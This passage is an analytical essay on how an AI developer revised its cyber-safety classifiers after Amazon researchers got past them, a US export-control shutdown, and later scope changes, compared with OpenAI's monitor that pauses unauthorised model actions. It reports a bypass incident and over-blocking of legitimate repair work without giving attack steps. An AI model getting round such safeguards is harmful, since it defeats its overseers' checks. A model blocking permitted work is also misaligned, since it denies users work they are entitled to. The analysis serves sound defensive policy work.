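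The 5% figure is a poor baseline for the cyber classifier because it also covers both biology and attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers.

Users soon complained that the safeguards blocked requests for secure code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days after the launch, cited users' complaints about overly broad safeguards as a sign of the safeguards' strength. That is weak evidence, because a badly trained classifier can block a maintainer who wants secure code and still miss an attacker. Fable 5 seems to have made both errors in its first week.

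### The Amazon report and the export controls

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and obtained several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic first, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

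Accounts of the next day differ. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat. An official said the two sides had already talked for hours that morning and that Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that export rules cover such use, since someone who only sends prompts never receives the model's code or weights.

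Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson told Axios only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Amazon's concerns, that these centred on Fable's ability to write proofs of concept. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every developer's frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

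The government's account is mostly about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. These statements don't identify the capability that alarmed officials. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models made possible.

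On 12 June, Anthropic described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, but didn't mention an exploit. Its 30 June account included the exploit demonstration and reported that every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit. Two outside experts broadly agreed that the results were ordinary, though neither was neutral. Katie Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request, and Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved, organised the open letter against the order.

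Anthropic compared the answers in the report with other models' answers, while the government seems to have compared the models themselves. An official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Even a harmless answer can be a warning if the same technique would also unlock work that only the strongest model can do. Trying the technique on harder tasks would show whether it does. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument, but the government hasn't published the assessment that Kessler described.

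A letter of 26 June allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations but left Fable 5 restricted, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 came back first, despite its weaker safeguards, because the government could choose who used it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

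### The July classifier

Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

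The written scope had not narrowed. The categories that Anthropic published soon afterwards listed debugging as benign and treated finding flaws that other models can find as low risk. For the image parser's maintainer, (b) was as legitimate as on 9 June but was now more likely to fail.

The new classifier wasn't clearly more accurate either. It caught more uses of one technique but wrongly blocked more ordinary work, and Anthropic published a figure only for the first effect. Anthropic said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. *H* in the threshold rule, the harm that a block prevents, was therefore close to zero, and even a small rise in false positives would have outweighed the benefit. The better argument for the change is that nobody could use Fable 5 until the government lifted its controls, and the new classifier probably helped to get them lifted. That is a reason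 to accept the classifier for a while, though blocking more ordinary work to catch this technique is still a bad trade for maintainers.

### A wider scope in September

Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, and Amazon's researchers had worked with source code. So less than twelve weeks after the export controls, the public model was meant to do most of what they had reported.

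Anthropic changed the scope and the classifier together, but two tests in the system card for Fable 5.1 help separate their effects. In the first, Anthropic sampled real requests for help finding vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive requests than Fable 5, and about as many as Claude Opus 5, which already had the wider scope. This result mostly reflects the scope change, because the old rules restricted many of these requests.

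The second test used defensive sessions, such as secure coding and patching known flaws. This work was benign under both the old and new rules, so permitting more activities can't directly explain why Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it. A looser threshold could explain it, but should also have let more attacks through. Fable 5.1 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did, so the classifier had probably become more accurate.

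Anthropic partly credits the revised policy for this improvement. When a scope restricts finding vulnerabilities, ordinary repairs are close to the boundary. Moving the boundary to exploitation puts those repairs further from anything restricted, so a classifier of the same quality will make fewer mistakes on them. A developer deciding whether to permit (d) should count this as a benefit, since it also helps people who never ask for a search for vulnerabilities.

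Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more often than Opus 5's, because Anthropic had given the more capable model a wider margin.

### What a 60% fall in blocks can hide

At the September launch, Anthropic said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. In November, Pogorelec reported that Fable 5.2 had reduced cyber blocks by about another 60%, biology blocks by about 40%, and all blocks by about 55%. If nearly all blocks were in those two categories, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cyber.

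The two cyber figures can't reliably be multiplied to give a total reduction since the summer. Doing so would leave 40% of 40%, or 16%, of cyber blocks, an 84% reduction. But the September figure is per session and applies to some users, while the November figure comes from early testing across three products. The baseline for the September figure is also unclear. If Anthropic measured from the July classifier, part of the reduction only reversed July's increase.

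A more basic problem is that both figures count blocks rather than errors. In the invented example below, a developer runs the same traffic through an old version that restricts searches of source code and a new one that permits them.

| Request | Blocked by the old version | Blocked by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of source code | 500, as intended | 60, in error |
| Ordinary repairs | 350, in error | 200, in error |
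| Exploits and other attacks | 150, as intended | 140, as intended |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

Blocks fall by 60%, but errors fall by only 26%, from 350 to 260. Errors also rise from 35% of all blocks to 65%, so a blocked user who complains is now more likely to be right. The new version lets through ten attacks that the old one stopped, and those ten are counted as part of the improvement in the headline figure.

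The number of blocks can also fall because programmers take some work, such as fixing memory errors, to other models. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Programmers who stay with Fable may learn to avoid words that trigger blocks, which also lowers the count without improving the classifier.

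The November fall is probably closer to a real gain in accuracy than the September one, because there is no sign of another large change in scope. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before, which is some evidence that it did not simply loosen them. Anthropic could settle the question by running both classifiers on one stored sample of traffic and publishing each version's errors under its own scope and the attacks it missed.

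### OpenAI's warning before Astra

By contrast, OpenAI warned users on 1 September, two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. Extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Widening the cyber scope wouldn't prevent all of these interruptions, because OpenAI also runs a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. A task that reaches the model through another program stops. An agent repairing the image parser overnight could therefore halt because of something it did, even though the maintainer's request was allowed.

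Astra's default scope resembles Fable 5.1's, since both allow security review of code and block exploits. OpenAI's post describes an interruption more clearly than Anthropic's launch post does, but does not estimate how often one would happen. Its figures cover a set of attempts to get past the cyber safeguards, of which Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than Sol, but that result covers challenging requests of many kinds, so it is weak evidence about software repair.

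OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the safeguards and to extend advanced cyber work from a small group of testers to Daybreak Blue. Three months later, Blue members still get the standard safeguards on Astra. A warning about temporary friction would be more useful if it included a date for reviewing the friction.

### A procedure for the next revision

A developer can plan for most of the events that made Anthropic revise its safeguards. The first step is to work out what kind of problem has appeared:

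| Trigger | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Someone reports a bypass | Whether weaker models give the same answers, and whether the technique works on harder tasks |
| A new model is much more capable | What uplift it would provide under the existing scope |
| Other models catch up | Whether the restriction still denies attackers anything |
| Legitimate users keep meeting blocks | Whether the written scope allows the work |

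The classifier needs work if the scope forbids the reported behaviour, while the scope needs to change if it permits behaviour that experts still find dangerous. When the behaviour falls in the safety margin, as Anthropic judged in the Amazon case, the developer may not need to change anything, but it will still have to quickly show its evidence to whoever raised the concern. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic argued on 12 June that other available models could do the same, but officials weren't persuaded. Anthropic didn't publish the detailed results for each model until 30 June. Standing arrangements for sharing such evidence would help. Anthropic has since opened a reporting channel for bypasses, promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels, and offered the government early access to new safeguards as well as new models.

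Before a change goes live, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same material, including a maintenance test set, a sample of recent traffic and every bypass found so far. OpenAI retests old bypasses before a launch. The test labels need updating first. If they still count refusal as the only correct response to every search from the Amazon report, Fable 5.1 will be marked as failing whenever it does what the new scope allows. The developer should also decide in advance how many extra false positives it will accept, because after a public incident there is strong pressure to accept any number. Outside testers should examine both versions, as the Commerce Department's testing centre did with Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the July change.

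Users need to know which kind of change has happened. If the developer announces only that "We improved our safeguards", the parser's maintainer can't tell whether to retry a search that failed in August. The developer could publish a dated list of changes, explaining that the model now accepts searches of source code, that it still refuses searches of compiled programs, and that any block on an ordinary repair is an error worth reporting. The list doesn't have to describe the bypass that prompted a revision. The developer should warn users before narrowing the scope, unless an attack is under way, because an agent may be halfway through a job that depends on the old rule.

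A restriction is easier to reverse than a permission. A developer can withdraw an overcautious classifier overnight but can't take back flaws that the model has already reported to strangers. Emergency restrictions can therefore start quickly, as long as they carry an expiry date by which the developer must either justify the disruption or remove them. An expiry date would have suited the July classifier. New permissions should start small. Anthropic allowed searches of source code on Opus 5 before Fable 5.1. Whether or not the company meant this as a trial, it could observe the new rule on a model that was much worse at writing exploits.

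For either kind of change, the developer should keep the previous classifier ready to run and record the conditions for restoring it. Those might be a confirmed attack that relied on newly permitted help, or a block rate on ordinary repairs above an agreed limit.

It also needs an emergency measure less drastic than switching off the model. One option is to send everything the first-stage probe flags as cyber-related to the fallback model until the review is over. In June, this would have inconvenienced security teams but left Fable 5 available for other work. The measure would not have satisfied Lutnick's order, which restricted who could use the model at all, so Anthropic would have had to offer it before the letter arrived.

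Users must also be able to see a rollback. If the developer withdraws permission for (d) while an agent is searching the image parser, the agent should report which files it hasn't checked. Otherwise the maintainer may mistake an unfinished search for a clean result and release the parser with an overflow still in it.
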